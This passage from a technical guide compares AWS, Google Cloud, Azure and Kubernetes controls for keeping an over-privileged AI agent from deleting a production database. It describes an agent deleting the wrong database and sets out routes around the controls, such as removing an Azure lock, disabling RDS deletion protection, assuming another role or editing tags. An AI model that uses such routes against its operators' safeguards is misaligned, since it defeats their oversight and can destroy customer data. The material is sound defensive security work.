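For the staging repair, the retailer's software could give the agent a read-only session to diagnose the fault, then a second session that allows it to restart the database. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends agent sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, a session policy for each task, and a permissions boundary on every agent role in case someone changes the role's policies.

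Session policies are optional, and administrators have no direct way to require them because none of the conditions AWS lists for assuming a role checks whether the caller passed one. Session policies are safest when trusted software assumes the role and gives the agent only the narrowed credential. If the agent can assume the role itself, it can request another session without the policy. Users of a ready-made coding assistant usually can't add session policies to its requests, because that requires changing the code that obtains the credentials.

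AWS's *Understanding permissions* describes two controls for software vendors that need access to customers' accounts. Temporary permissions, which work like session policies, cover the initial setup, and permission boundaries limit the roles that remain afterward. Nobody can edit a boundary once AWS has approved it, so a vendor that wants different limits has to register a new one and ask the customer to accept it.

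| | Permission boundary | Session policy | SCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it caps | One user or role | One temporary session | Every principal in the member accounts it covers |
| Who sets it | An administrator in the account | The program that assumes the role | Normally an administrator in the management account |
| Maximum size | 6,144 characters | 2,048 characters | 10,240 characters per policy |
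| If the agent switches to another role in the account | No longer applies | No longer applies | Still applies |

### When the agent uses a different role

In its blog post about agents, AWS recommends permission boundaries and SCPs for coding assistants and says they limit an agent "regardless of which role the developer selects". This is true of SCPs within the accounts they cover, but it is true of boundaries only if every role the developer could select has one.

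The mistake in the running example could have happened in two ways. If the engineer attached AdministratorAccess to agent-staging, the boundary on that role prevents the deletion. If the engineer instead configured the agent to use an existing administrator role, the boundary on agent-staging doesn't apply, because AWS checks the role that makes the request. AWS then deletes orders-db unless the administrator role has its own boundary that blocks the deletion. The second mistake is probably common, since developers often give a coding assistant the role they use every day.

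The retailer could also put a boundary on the engineers' everyday role, but AWS says in the same post that this restricts all use of the role. An engineer could no longer use it to retire orders-db or repair production. AWS therefore recommends boundaries mainly for roles that a company creates for agents. AWS can also apply some rules only to requests that arrive through its own MCP servers, which does not affect the engineer's direct use of the role.

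*When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* gives a second reason not to put boundaries on developers. They perform so many tasks that a list of everything they may do can exceed the 6,144-character policy limit. The paper recommends boundaries for the roles that developers create, and SCPs or ordinary policies for the developers themselves.

When an agent assumes a second role, AWS evaluates that role's policies and ignores those on the original credential, so the first role's permission boundary no longer applies. The retailer can prevent this with an explicit Deny on sts:AssumeRole in the agent's boundary. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* also suggests labeling roles as belonging to agents or people, and using an SCP to stop agents' roles from assuming people's roles.

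Neither rule helps if the agent finds an engineer's credential on the machine or receives one at the start, because its requests then use the engineer's role. The retailer can keep such credentials off machines where agents run, but a rule that must apply to every credential in the shop account belongs in an SCP.

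## Organization-wide policies in Google Cloud and Azure

Neither Google Cloud nor Azure has an exact equivalent of the SCP. Google Cloud uses three controls instead. Deny policies forbid actions on some of a company's resources, principal access boundary policies list the resources that a set of principals may reach, and Organization Policy constraints limit how people may configure resources. Azure relies mostly on Azure Policy, which checks configuration, but it also has deny assignments, which forbid actions.

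A Google Cloud organization contains folders, and folders contain projects. Suppose the retailer keeps both databases in Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service, with orders-db in a project called shop-production and the staging copy in shop-staging. Both projects belong to a folder called shop. In Google Cloud, a role is a named set of permissions that an administrator grants to a principal, not an identity that someone takes on. The engineer means to grant the agent a small role on shop-staging but grants it Owner, the broadest role, on the whole folder, and both projects inherit the grant. Owner includes cloudsql.instances.delete, the permission needed to delete orders-db, so without further limits Google deletes the database when the agent requests it.

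### How Google Cloud checks a request

Google Cloud's *Policy types* describes the check in three stages, although the system actually evaluates all the policies at once:

1. If principal access boundary policies apply to the principal and none of them lists the resource, Google refuses the request.
2. If a deny policy forbids the permission on that resource or on anything above it, Google refuses the request.
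3. If no allow policy on the resource or above it grants the permission, Google refuses the request. Otherwise the request succeeds.

The result resembles the AWS formula, with the boundaries as the cap.

### Deny policies

An administrator attaches a deny policy to a project, a folder or the organization, and everything below inherits it. A more permissive policy lower in the tree cannot undo it. As Google Cloud's *Deny policies* explains, each rule names the principals and permissions it covers and can list exceptions to both. The retailer could attach this rule to shop-production:

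```
{
  "deniedPrincipals": ["principalSet://goog/public:all"],
  "exceptionPrincipals": ["principalSet://goog/group/database-admins@example.com"],
  "deniedPermissions": [
    "cloudsql.googleapis.com/instances.delete",
    "cloudresourcemanager.googleapis.com/projects.delete"
  ]
}
```

The first line applies to every principal, inside or outside the organization. If the agent tries to delete orders-db, Google Cloud denies the request even though the agent has the Owner role. The rule also blocks deletion of the shop-production project, because an Owner could otherwise delete the database by deleting the project.

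One such rule limits both the retailer's own principals and a contractor's, a job that AWS splits between SCPs and RCPs. Google Cloud's *IAM principals* also lists service agents, the Google-managed accounts that services use to do their work, among the principals that a deny policy can name. In AWS, neither SCPs nor RCPs apply to service-linked roles.

Google lets customers deny only some permissions. Its examples deny project deletion, but the retailer should confirm that the Cloud SQL permission is on the supported list before relying on the rule. Schmidt (2025) writes in *Just say no* that most Google Cloud services support deny policies and advises customers to check new ones. For some services, administrators can use a wildcard to deny a group of permissions, including any that Google adds to it later.

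A deny rule cannot target orders-db by name, because its conditions can check only tags, such as env: prod. This avoids the renaming trick that defeats a narrow SCP, but it makes project layout more important. If both databases were in one project, a rule without a condition would also stop the agent from rebuilding the staging copy.

With tags, the retailer can write one rule for the whole organization instead of one for each production project. Google Cloud gives two examples. One denies deletion of projects tagged "prod", and the other denies deletion of every project not tagged "test". The second is safer because it also protects production projects that nobody tagged. If Google cannot evaluate a condition, it applies the denial. Anyone who can change a project's tags can switch the rule off for that project, so the retailer has to restrict that permission too.

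An agent can also get past the rule through the exception list. Schmidt suggests using the list for "break-glass" accounts, which people use only in emergencies. If an engineer in the database-admins group runs an agent under their own account, the exception covers the agent too. The retailer can reduce this risk by adding people to the group only for the length of a task.

### Principal access boundaries

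A principal access boundary lists the projects, folders or organizations where a set of principals may use the permissions they have. It cannot allow access to one database and block another in the same project. An AWS permission boundary has a similar name but lists the actions that one user or role may perform.

To keep agents in staging, the retailer could write this policy, called staging-only:

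```
{
  "rules": [
    {
      "description": "Agents may reach only the staging project",
      "resources": ["//cloudresourcemanager.googleapis.com/projects/shop-staging"],
      "effect": "ALLOW"
    }
  ],
  "enforcementVersion": "4"
}
```

The policy's only available effect is ALLOW, which makes a resource eligible for access but doesn't grant access. A principal can reach an eligible resource only if an allow policy also grants access. The policy that sets eligibility applies only after an administrator binds it to a principal set, such as all the agent identities in a project or everyone in the organization.

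Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies* sets out the rules for deciding whether a boundary blocks a request. For the deletion of orders-db, they work like this:

1. Google finds every boundary policy bound to a set that contains the agent. If there are none, every resource in Google Cloud is eligible, including resources that belong to other companies.
2. It checks whether those policies can block cloudsql.instances.delete. If they can't, they have no effect on the request.
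3. It looks for a policy that makes shop-production eligible, either directly or through the folder or organization above it. One is enough to let the request continue.
4. If no policy does so, Google refuses the request.

If staging-only is the agent's only boundary policy, Google blocks the deletion at the last step. The Owner role still applies in shop-staging, so the agent can finish its repair.

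### How a second policy can widen access

The first boundary policy applied to a principal narrows its access from all resources to those listed in the policy. A second policy can only add to that list, because the principal may access any resource listed in at least one of its policies.

This can cause trouble when a company combines two sensible rules. Google Cloud recommends boundaries for keeping a company's principals away from resources it doesn't own. Suppose the retailer's security team does this with a policy called own-organization, which lists the retailer's whole organization, and binds it to every principal there. Another team has already bound staging-only to the agents. Both policies now apply to the agent:

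```
staging-only      = { shop-staging }
own-organization  = { shop-staging, shop-production, all other retailer projects }

Google boundaries:   staging-only ∪ own-organization = all retailer projects
SCPs at two levels:  staging-only ∩ own-organization = { shop-staging }
```

The security team meant to add a restriction but canceled a stricter one, because the union makes shop-production eligible again. The agent can then delete orders-db.

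SCPs form a union within each level and intersect across levels, so a broad SCP at the root does not cancel a narrower one on an OU. Google's boundaries do not intersect by level. An organization's principal set contains the principals of all its projects, and Google combines the policies bound to the organization's and projects' principal sets into one union.

| Boundary policies that apply to the agent | Where the agent may use its permissions | Request to delete orders-db |
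|---|---|---|
| None | Anywhere in Google Cloud | Succeeds |
| staging-only | shop-staging | Refused |
| staging-only and own-organization | All the retailer's projects | Succeeds |

The retailer can fix this by exempting agents with a condition on the own-organization policy's binding. Conditions can check a principal's type or exact identity. The agents lose no protection, because the staging-only policy already keeps them inside the organization.

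Replacing a policy can also temporarily widen an agent's access. If an administrator removes staging-only first and no other boundary applies, the agent may reach everything until the replacement is in place. Google advises customers to keep at least one policy on the principal during the change.

### Enforcement versions and evaluation errors

A boundary can block only the permissions in its enforcement version, a numbered list that Google extends from time to time. In Google Cloud's example, Lee has permission to take snapshots of data-processing jobs and has a boundary that covers only example.com. If the boundary's enforcement version does not include the snapshot permission, Lee can still take snapshots in other organizations.

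Whether staging-only protects orders-db depends on the policy's version. Google Cloud's *Permissions that principal access boundary policies block* shows that version 3, which Google released in May 2025, added every Cloud SQL permission. With version 2, staging-only would list the right project but wouldn't stop the deletion.

Version 4 added Secret Manager, Google's service for storing passwords and keys. Under version 3, an agent with the Owner role could not delete the production database itself, but it could read the database's password from shop-production, log in and drop every table. Version 3 was still the default for new policies in June 2026, so an administrator had to choose version 4 to prevent this.

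Existing policies keep their current version until someone updates them. Administrators can set the version to "latest", but Google advises against it because a new version might suddenly cut off access that people need. The "latest" setting follows the default version, which can be up to four weeks behind the newest.

Google's documentation is unclear about how boundary policies with different versions combine. For example, staging-only might use version 3 and own-organization version 2. According to Google Cloud's overview of policy types, a policy counts only if it can block the permission in question, so Google would ignore own-organization and refuse the deletion. According to the page on boundaries, which has no such limit, a resource is eligible if any policy on the principal lists it, so the deletion would go ahead. Using the same version for all boundary policies avoids this ambiguity.

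If Google encounters an error while evaluating a boundary, it refuses the request. The most common cause is a new principal whose details have not yet spread through Google's systems, and waiting and retrying fixes this. A company that creates an agent for each task may therefore see each agent's first requests refused. The company could tell its agents that these early refusals may be temporary, since an agent that takes a refusal as permanent may look for a way around it.

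An agent with the Owner role on the shop folder cannot loosen its boundary by binding a broader one. Binding a boundary requires permission on the organization as well as on the principal set, according to Google Cloud's *Create and apply principal access boundary policies*. Creating a boundary also requires an organization-level role.

The agent might instead create a new service account, the Google identity for software, and act through it. If the boundary covers the project's whole principal set, it covers the new service account automatically. AWS permission boundaries need a special condition to do this. But if the agent finds and uses an engineer's credential, only the engineer's boundaries apply. The deny policy on shop-production would still stop the deletion unless the engineer is on its exception list.

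### Support for agent identities in 2026

Google must distinguish agents from other software to bind a boundary to agents alone. It does this with Agent Identity, which became generally available on 22 April 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, each agent gets its own identity and a certificate that lasts 24 hours. Other principals can't impersonate the agent, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it as they can for a service account.

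Support for agent identities did not reach all policy types at the same time. In *What's new in IAM*, Google's summary of its announcements at Cloud Next 2026, Hemrajani described deny policies for agent identities as generally available and boundaries as a preview. An April copy of Google Cloud's *Principal identifiers* still marked agents as a preview in deny policies and did not list them for boundaries. The September edition lists agents under both with no preview mark, and the November description of boundaries has no mark either.

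Boundaries for agents have therefore probably left preview, but Google Cloud's *IAM release notes* up to 22 August contain no formal announcement, though this edition leaves out some entries. A company that needs Google's full support commitments should ask Google before relying on these boundaries.

The documentation is also inconsistent about whether a deny policy can name a whole group of agents. In August, Google Cloud stated in a table that this was not possible, but then gave an example of a policy that did it. The table is probably out of date, because the September list of identifiers includes formats for all agents in a project and all agents in an organization.

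Administrators can bind boundaries only to sets of agents, though they can add a condition that narrows a binding to one agent. If someone deletes that agent and deploys a replacement, the replacement gets a new identity even if its name and code are the same, so policies that named the old agent do not apply to it. A deny rule or boundary for every agent in the project covers the replacement from the start.

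Two samples in Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* don't match their stated purposes. The deny policy is supposed to stop agents from creating or deleting storage buckets, but it lists the permission to create IAM roles instead of the permission to create buckets. The boundary is supposed to confine agents to one folder, but the command binds it to every identity in the organization, so employees and ordinary software would also be confined to that folder unless another boundary widened their access.

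Agent Identity also covers only agents on Google's Agent Runtime, Gemini Enterprise and Cloud Run. A coding assistant on an engineer's laptop normally uses the engineer's own Google account, so rules for agents do not affect it. The retailer can cover that case with the deny policy for all principals.

### Organization Policy constraints

Deny policies and boundaries control who may act and where, while an Organization Policy constraint limits how resources can be configured, no matter who makes the request. Hemrajani's examples are restricting agents to certain regions and preventing them from creating public IP addresses. Administrators can also write custom constraints, which by 2026 covered more than 130 Google Cloud products and services.

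A constraint on configuration does not stop the request to delete orders-db, because a deletion leaves no configuration to check. But a constraint could have prevented the engineer's earlier mistake of making the agent an Owner. The sample setup that Schmidt describes includes a custom constraint that blocks use of the Owner role. With that constraint on the shop folder, Google would have rejected the role assignment, and the agent would never have had permission to delete orders-db.

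The constraint prevents only the mistakes it covers. The engineer could instead have granted the agent the Cloud SQL administrator role, which is much narrower than Owner but still permits the deletion. A new constraint also does not revoke an Owner role that someone granted earlier.

According to Google Cloud, organizations created since 3 May 2024 start with default constraints that prevent people from creating or uploading service account keys. This makes an agent less likely to find one of these long-lived credentials on a developer's machine.

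### Azure management groups and the deny effect

Azure also arranges resources in a tree. A root management group is at the top, and companies can nest further management groups up to six levels below it. Management groups contain subscriptions, which contain resource groups, which contain resources. Subscriptions inherit the roles and policies that administrators assign to the management groups above them, and a management group with no policies assigned restricts nothing. Azure does not exempt any subscription because of its position in the tree, whereas AWS exempts its management account.

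Suppose the retailer keeps both databases in Azure SQL, in a subscription called shop, and the engineer mistakenly gives the agent the Owner role on that subscription. Azure Policy is the most common guardrail at this level. Each policy has a condition on a resource's properties and an effect that follows when the condition is true. This one prevents anyone from exposing a database server to the internet:

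```
{
  "if": {
    "allOf": [
      { "field": "type", "equals": "Microsoft.Sql/servers" },
      { "field": "Microsoft.Sql/servers/publicNetworkAccess", "notEquals": "Disabled" }
    ]
  },
  "then": { "effect": "deny" }
}
```

When a request would create or update a resource, Azure compares the proposed result with every policy that applies. If a policy with the deny effect matches, Azure rejects the request before passing it to the database service. If the agent can't connect to the staging copy and tries to open its server to the internet, Azure rejects the change, although an Owner could normally make it.

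The deny effect does not apply to deletions. When the agent asks to delete orders-db, Azure deletes the database because the Owner role permits it. The policy may even make recovery harder. If an agent deletes a database server in order to rebuild it, Azure can reject the replacement because its settings break a rule. To block deletion, Azure customers use resource locks or a separate policy effect called denyAction.

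If the staging server is already open to the internet when someone assigns the policy, Azure marks it as noncompliant but does not change it. Azure can then reject any later update that leaves the server open, even if an agent is only trying to fix something unrelated.

When several policies apply to a resource, the result is "cumulative most restrictive", according to Microsoft Learn. The resource has to satisfy all of them, so adding a deny policy can only narrow what is allowed, as with SCPs at different levels. Administrators can exclude parts of the hierarchy when they assign a policy, or exempt individual resources later.

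An agent that is Owner of the shop subscription can change policies assigned there, but not those assigned to a management group above it. Exempting a resource from one of those higher-level policies requires a permission on the policy assignment. The retailer should therefore assign its guardrails to a management group on which no agent has a role.

### Azure deny assignments

Azure's closest equivalent of an explicit deny is the deny assignment. It blocks specific principals from performing specific actions at a given place in the tree, even if a role allows those actions. If a deny assignment blocked the agent from deleting orders-db, Azure would refuse the agent's deletion request despite its Owner role.

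As of 2025, Microsoft Learn stated that customers could not create deny assignments directly. Azure created them on a customer's behalf for particular features, mainly managed applications and deployment stacks. In a managed application, a software vendor runs resources inside the customer's subscription, and the deny assignment keeps the customer from altering them. Microsoft may have since relaxed this restriction, so a company should check the current documentation before designing around it.

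A deployment stack is a group of resources that Azure creates from a template and manages as a unit. Whoever creates the stack can choose a setting that denies deletion, or one that denies both changes and deletion, and Azure then creates the deny assignments. The retailer could protect orders-db in three steps:

1. A platform engineer defines orders-db and its server in a template. The server belongs there because deleting it would delete its databases.
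2. The engineer creates the stack at a management group, directs its deployment to the shop subscription and chooses the setting that denies deletion.
3. The agent, as Owner of the subscription, asks to delete orders-db. Azure finds the deny assignment and refuses.

The staging copy is outside the stack, so the agent can still rebuild it. Creating the stack at the management group matters because an Owner of the scope that holds a stack can change its settings.

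This protection is narrower than an SCP. It covers only control-plane operations on resources that the stack manages, so it doesn't protect a production database that someone creates by hand. The stack's creator can also exempt up to five principals and a list of actions.

### The three clouds compared

| Cloud and limit | What it attaches to | How several policies combine | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
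| AWS: SCP | The organization's root, an OU or an account | Allows form a union within a level and an intersection across levels; any Deny wins | The management account, service-linked roles, AWS service principals and outsiders |
| AWS: RCP | The organization's root, an OU or an account | Any Deny wins | Resources in the management account, service-linked roles and unsupported services |
| Google Cloud: deny policy | The organization, a folder or a project | Any denial wins | Listed exceptions and permissions that Google does not let customers deny |
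| Google Cloud: principal access boundary | A set of principals | Union, so an extra policy can widen access | Principals outside the set and permissions outside the enforcement version |
| Google Cloud: Organization Policy | The organization, a folder or a project | Lower levels inherit constraints, but an authorized administrator can often override them there | Actions that do not set the configuration in question, such as deleting a database |
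| Azure: Azure Policy with the deny effect | A management group, subscription or resource group | A resource must satisfy every policy | Deletions, excluded parts of the tree and exempted resources |
| Azure: deny assignment from a deployment stack | Resources that the stack manages | Any denial wins | Up to five excluded principals, excluded actions and resources outside the stack |

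## Resource locks and other blocks on deletion

Azure's deny effect does not apply to deletions, so the retailer needs another control to keep an agent from deleting orders-db. The simplest is a resource lock.

### Azure's two lock levels

Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* describes two levels of lock. A CanNotDelete lock lets authorized users read and change a resource but stops anyone from deleting it. A ReadOnly lock also blocks changes, which leaves everyone with roughly the permissions of Azure's Reader role.

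Administrators can lock a subscription, a resource group or a single resource, but not a management group. Everything inside a locked subscription or resource group inherits the lock, including resources added later. If several locks apply, the most restrictive one takes precedence, so a CanNotDelete lock on a database does not loosen a ReadOnly lock on its resource group.

Suppose the retailer keeps orders-db and its server in a resource group called orders-production, and the staging copy in another called orders-staging. Both groups are in the shop subscription, where the agent is an Owner by mistake. A lock on the whole subscription would stop the agent from rebuilding the staging copy, so an administrator locks only the production group:

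```
{
  "type": "Microsoft.Authorization/locks",
  "apiVersion": "2016-09-01",
  "name": "keep-orders",
  "properties": {
    "level": "CanNotDelete",
    "notes": "Live customer orders. Ask the platform team before removing."
  }
}
```

Azure rejects the agent's request to delete orders-db. Locks apply in addition to roles, so even an owner has to remove the lock first, as Microsoft's *Use resource locks to protect resources* explains. Deleting the whole resource group also fails, because a CanNotDelete lock on any resource in it blocks deletion of the entire group, including the resources without locks.

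Moving the database might get around the lock, however. Microsoft states that a ReadOnly lock on a resource group prevents anyone from moving resources out of the group, but does not say this about a CanNotDelete lock. The retailer should test whether an Owner can move the orders-db server to an unlocked group and delete it there. A lock also does not stop someone from canceling the subscription, although Azure then deactivates the resources and deletes them only after a waiting period.

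Locks apply only to the control plane. Even with a ReadOnly lock on the database server, an agent that logs in to orders-db can delete every order. Azure Storage has two commands for deleting a file share, one on the control plane and one on the data plane, and a lock on the storage account blocks only the control-plane command.

### Side effects of locks

A ReadOnly lock can block operations that don't seem to change anything, because Azure handles some of them as POST requests, a type of web request that submits data, which the lock blocks. For example, nobody can list the access keys of a storage account with a ReadOnly lock. Software that fetches the keys each time it starts would fail, though users can still reach files and queues through their own Microsoft identities. A ReadOnly lock on a resource group also prevents everyone from starting or restarting its virtual machines, so an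 agent sent to repair a server in that group could not try a restart.

CanNotDelete has fewer side effects, but one is that it blocks the deletion of role assignments on the locked resource or group. If the engineer had made the agent an Owner of orders-production instead of the whole subscription, nobody could have revoked that role without first removing the lock.

The practitioner's guide *Azure Authorization* (Journey of the Geek, 2024) recommends ReadOnly locks for critical infrastructure that rarely changes, such as ExpressRoute circuits, which connect a company's network to Azure.

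### When the agent can remove the lock

Removing a lock requires the Microsoft.Authorization/locks/* permission or the broader Microsoft.Authorization/*. The Owner and User Access Administrator roles include it, as do a few specialized roles such as Locks Contributor, which Microsoft's *What's new in Azure RBAC documentation* dates to February 2025. The Contributor role, which lets people manage resources but not control who can access them, does not.

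The agent is an Owner, so it can get past the lock in four steps:

1. It asks to delete orders-db, and Azure refuses because of the lock on orders-production.
2. It lists the locks on the group and finds keep-orders.
3. It asks Azure to delete keep-orders. According to Microsoft's *Management Locks*, this takes a single request, and the Owner role permits it.
4. It asks to delete orders-db again, and Azure deletes the database.

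The lock may still help, because this agent picked the wrong database, and a refusal or the note about live orders might lead it to notice the mistake. But an agent that is sure of its plan may treat the lock as another obstacle to the repair.

Journey of the Geek points out the same weakness in automated deployment pipelines. Companies often give a pipeline the Owner role because it has to assign roles to the services it deploys, so anyone who can run code through the pipeline can also remove locks. They might give a deployment agent the Owner role for the same reason.

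### When the agent cannot remove the lock

Suppose the engineer had mistakenly made the agent a Contributor instead. That role is still far too broad, since it lets the agent delete databases. But Azure rejects the request to delete orders-db because of the lock, and rejects the request to remove the lock because the Contributor role doesn't allow it, so orders-db survives.

This protection lasts only until someone gives the agent a broader role. A custom role that lists lock deletion under notActions has the same weakness. Journey of the Geek explains that notActions subtracts permissions from that role and is not an explicit deny, so a second role can grant them again.

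To stop an Owner from deleting the lock, the retailer needs a deny assignment on it. It could get one by adding the lock to the template of the deployment stack that protects orders-db and its server. The stack would then manage the lock, so Azure should refuse to delete it. Microsoft's description of the deny settings does not use a lock as an example, so the retailer should test this with an Owner account before relying on it.

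| The Owner agent's request | If it can remove the lock | If a deny assignment protects the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Delete orders-db | Refused | Refused |
| Delete the lock | Succeeds | Refused |
| Delete orders-db again | Succeeds | Refused |
| Log in to orders-db and delete every order | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last row assumes that the agent has a database password.

### Deny settings on deployment stacks

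In the second case in the table, the stack also protects the database directly. Microsoft's *Create and deploy Azure deployment stacks in Bicep* calls the two protective settings DenyDelete and DenyWriteAndDelete.

Neither setting covers resources that Azure creates implicitly. If the template defines a Kubernetes cluster, for example, the stack does not protect the virtual machines that Azure creates to run it. If the template defines a database server but not its databases, the stack protects the databases only if the stack's creator extended the settings to child resources.

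A stack can exclude up to five principals, which may be groups or individual identities. Microsoft recommends groups because administrators can change the members without updating the stack. Azure gives no error if someone lists more than five principals, so the retailer should count them. Microsoft says companies commonly exclude deployment pipelines, and an agent running inside an excluded pipeline could delete orders-db.

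Lifting the protection requires permission to manage deny settings at the scope that holds the stack. The Azure Deployment Stack Owner role includes this permission, but Azure Deployment Stack Contributor does not. In August 2026, Microsoft was still rolling out enforcement region by region, so a company should check that its region enforces the permission before giving an agent the Contributor role.

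Someone who can update the stack can also remove orders-db from the template. By default, Azure then keeps the database but stops protecting it. If the person chooses a delete option for the update, Azure deletes the database instead.

A 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Deployment stacks* also lists a known issue that let people bypass deny assignments by deleting the whole resource group, unless a resource in the group had an active lock. This is a good reason to use both controls, since the stack keeps the agent from removing the lock that blocks deletion of the group.

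Older guides may instead recommend Azure Blueprints, a preview feature whose locks also blocked users with the Owner role. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on Blueprints locks gives 11 July 2026 as the feature's deprecation date and directs customers to deployment stacks.

### The denyAction effect in Azure Policy

The retailer can use Azure Policy's denyAction effect to protect every production database, including ones that engineers later create outside a stack. Microsoft (2022) introduced the effect as a way to block requests "regardless of user permissions", but it can block only deletion.

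This rule covers database servers and databases with the tag env: prod:

```
{
  "if": {
    "allOf": [
      {
        "field": "type",
        "in": ["Microsoft.Sql/servers", "Microsoft.Sql/servers/databases"]
      },
      { "field": "tags.env", "equals": "prod" }
    ]
  },
  "then": {
    "effect": "denyAction",
    "details": {
      "actionNames": ["delete"],
      "cascadeBehaviors": { "resourceGroup": "deny" }
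    }
  }
}
```

If orders-db has the tag, Azure refuses the agent's request with a 403 (Forbidden) error. The rule has to name both servers and databases because, as Microsoft explains, protection does not pass between parent and child resources. A rule that named only databases would let the agent delete the server and orders-db with it, while one that named only servers would let it delete orders-db directly. The cascadeBehaviors setting extends the rule to deletion of the resource group, but Azure Policy does not prevent the loss of resources when someone deletes the subscription.

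As with tags in Google Cloud, an agent that can edit the tag can switch the rule off, and an Owner can normally edit tags. The retailer can avoid this by leaving out the tag condition and excluding orders-staging when it assigns the policy.

Journey of the Geek prefers denyAction to locks for preventing deletion, mainly because administrators can assign it at a management group. An agent that is only an Owner of the shop subscription cannot remove that assignment.

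However, a denyAction policy cannot prevent the deletion of a lock. Azure exempts locks from the effect, along with policy assignments, deny assignments and deployment stacks, so that administrators don't lock themselves out.

### Project liens in Google Cloud

Google Cloud's nearest equivalent to a lock is the lien, but it is much narrower. Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens* describes it as a block on deleting a project, and resourcemanager.projects.delete is the only permission it can restrict. An administrator could put one on shop-production with this command:

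```
gcloud alpha resource-manager liens create \
    --project=shop-production \
    --restrictions=resourcemanager.projects.delete \
    --reason="Holds live customer orders"
```

If the agent tries to delete the whole project, Google refuses until someone removes the lien. The lien does not apply if the agent tries to delete only orders-db, so Google deletes the database unless another control blocks the request.

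Anyone with the permission resourcemanager.projects.updateLiens can remove a lien. The Project lien modifier role includes this permission, and other roles may too. Google addresses its instructions to project owners, so the retailer should assume that the agent can remove the lien with its Owner role. The retailer's deny policy on shop-production is stronger protection because it also covers the database.

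Google also places some liens automatically. For instance, if a company allows resources in other projects to use service accounts from shop-production, Google puts a lien on shop-production, because deleting it would break those resources.

### Deletion protection in AWS

AWS has no general-purpose lock, but several of its services have their own protection settings. The one for orders-db is deletion protection in RDS. Nobody can delete the database while this setting is on. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, it is on by default for databases created in the web console. A script or template that creates databases should turn it on explicitly.

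Deletion protection has the same weakness as an Azure lock. The agent in the original example has an administrator role, so it can send a ModifyDBInstance request to turn off the protection and then retry the deletion. Turning it off causes no outage, so the shop's users wouldn't notice anything until the database was gone. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled*, a detection rule for security teams, detects this change in AWS logs. But the alert comes after the change, and an agent could delete the database seconds later.

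An SCP can stop the agent from changing the setting. The obvious rule would deny only requests that turn off deletion protection, but AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon RDS* lists no condition that checks this. The retailer has to deny ModifyDBInstance as a whole:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["rds:ModifyDBInstance", "rds:DeleteDBInstance"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:rds:*:*:db:orders-db",
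  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalARN": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/database-admin"
    }
  }
}
```

The rule also prevents the agent from renaming orders-db to avoid a Deny that matches the database's name, because renaming uses ModifyDBInstance. Because the rule also blocks ordinary maintenance, such as adding storage, it exempts a database-admin role. AWS uses the same kind of exemption in its sample SCPs. The retailer needs further Deny statements to stop the agent from using its administrator role to assume database-admin or change who may assume that role.

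Because this SCP already denies deletion, deletion protection mainly guards against mistakes by the people and software the SCP exempts. An engineer using database-admin still has to turn off deletion protection before deleting orders-db.

Other services and database types define protection differently. In Aurora, Amazon's clustered database service, the setting applies to the cluster that holds the data. AWS notes that someone can still delete a protected cluster's last database instance, the server that handles queries. The data survives, but the shop cannot use it until someone adds a new instance.

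## Kubernetes admission controllers

The limits described so far protect databases that a cloud provider manages. Many companies also run databases themselves on Kubernetes, where a request to delete one doesn't go through the provider. Programs in a Kubernetes cluster run in packages called containers. People, scripts and agents manage a cluster by sending requests to its API server. The server stores a description of everything that should be running, and the rest of Kubernetes makes the machines match it.

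Suppose the retailer runs orders-db in this way. A cluster is divided into namespaces, which are named groups of objects. The production database and its disk are in a namespace called orders-production, which has the label env: production, and the staging copy is in orders-staging. The engineer means to give the agent rights in orders-staging only, but mistakenly gives it cluster-admin, a built-in role that allows every action on every object in the cluster. The agent decides to delete the staging namespace and rebuild it, and again picks the wrong one:

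```
kubectl delete namespace orders-production
```

Deleting a namespace deletes everything inside it. In a message to Kubernetes developers titled *Protecting users of kubectl delete*, Zaneski (2021) warned that the command ran without further confirmation and that reports of accidental deletions seemed to be rising.

### From the request to storage

A change to a cluster passes through five stages, and admission controllers act at the third and fourth. The Kubernetes documentation describes the stages in this order, shown here with the agent's request:

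1. **Authentication.** The API server checks the credential and identifies the agent's service account. If this fails, it returns error 401.
2. **Authorization.** It checks whether the service account may delete namespaces. The cluster-admin role allows this. Without such a grant, the server would return error 403.
3. **Mutating admission.** Controllers at this stage can alter an object before the server stores it, for example by filling in default settings. A deletion gives them nothing to alter.
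4. **Validating admission.** Controllers at this stage can only accept or reject the request. One rejection ends it.
5. **Storage.** The server records the change in etcd, the cluster's own database. For a namespace, it records that deletion has begun, and Kubernetes then removes the contents.

With no rule at the fourth stage, the agent's request goes through and the retailer loses orders-db.

### Why cluster-admin does not get past admission

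A cluster can have several authorization modules, and a request may proceed if any one of them allows it. The usual module, role-based access control (RBAC), has no deny rules, so an administrator cannot remove a single permission from cluster-admin by adding another role. At the admission stage, however, any controller can reject the request, even if all the others accept it. Admission controllers apply regardless of the caller's role unless someone has written a rule that depends on it.

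Kubernetes has a built-in admission controller, NamespaceLifecycle, that prevents anyone from deleting three namespaces the system needs: default, kube-system and kube-public. It is on by default and applies even to an agent with cluster-admin. The retailer needs a similar rule for its own namespaces.

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) argues that the platform has to enforce good behavior from agents because prompts can only request it. The paper also points out that existing systems don't classify operations as reversible or irreversible. Kubernetes deletes a test namespace and a production namespace in the same way, so an administrator has to specify which deletions matter.

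### A rule that protects production namespaces

Administrators can write such a rule as a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which the API server evaluates in its own process. According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, the feature has been stable since version 1.30. Its rules use the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions that come out true or false. This policy rejects the deletion of any namespace labeled as production:

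```
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: keep-production
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["DELETE"]
      resources: ["namespaces"]
  validations:
  - expression: "oldObject.metadata.?labels.?env.orValue('') != 'production'"
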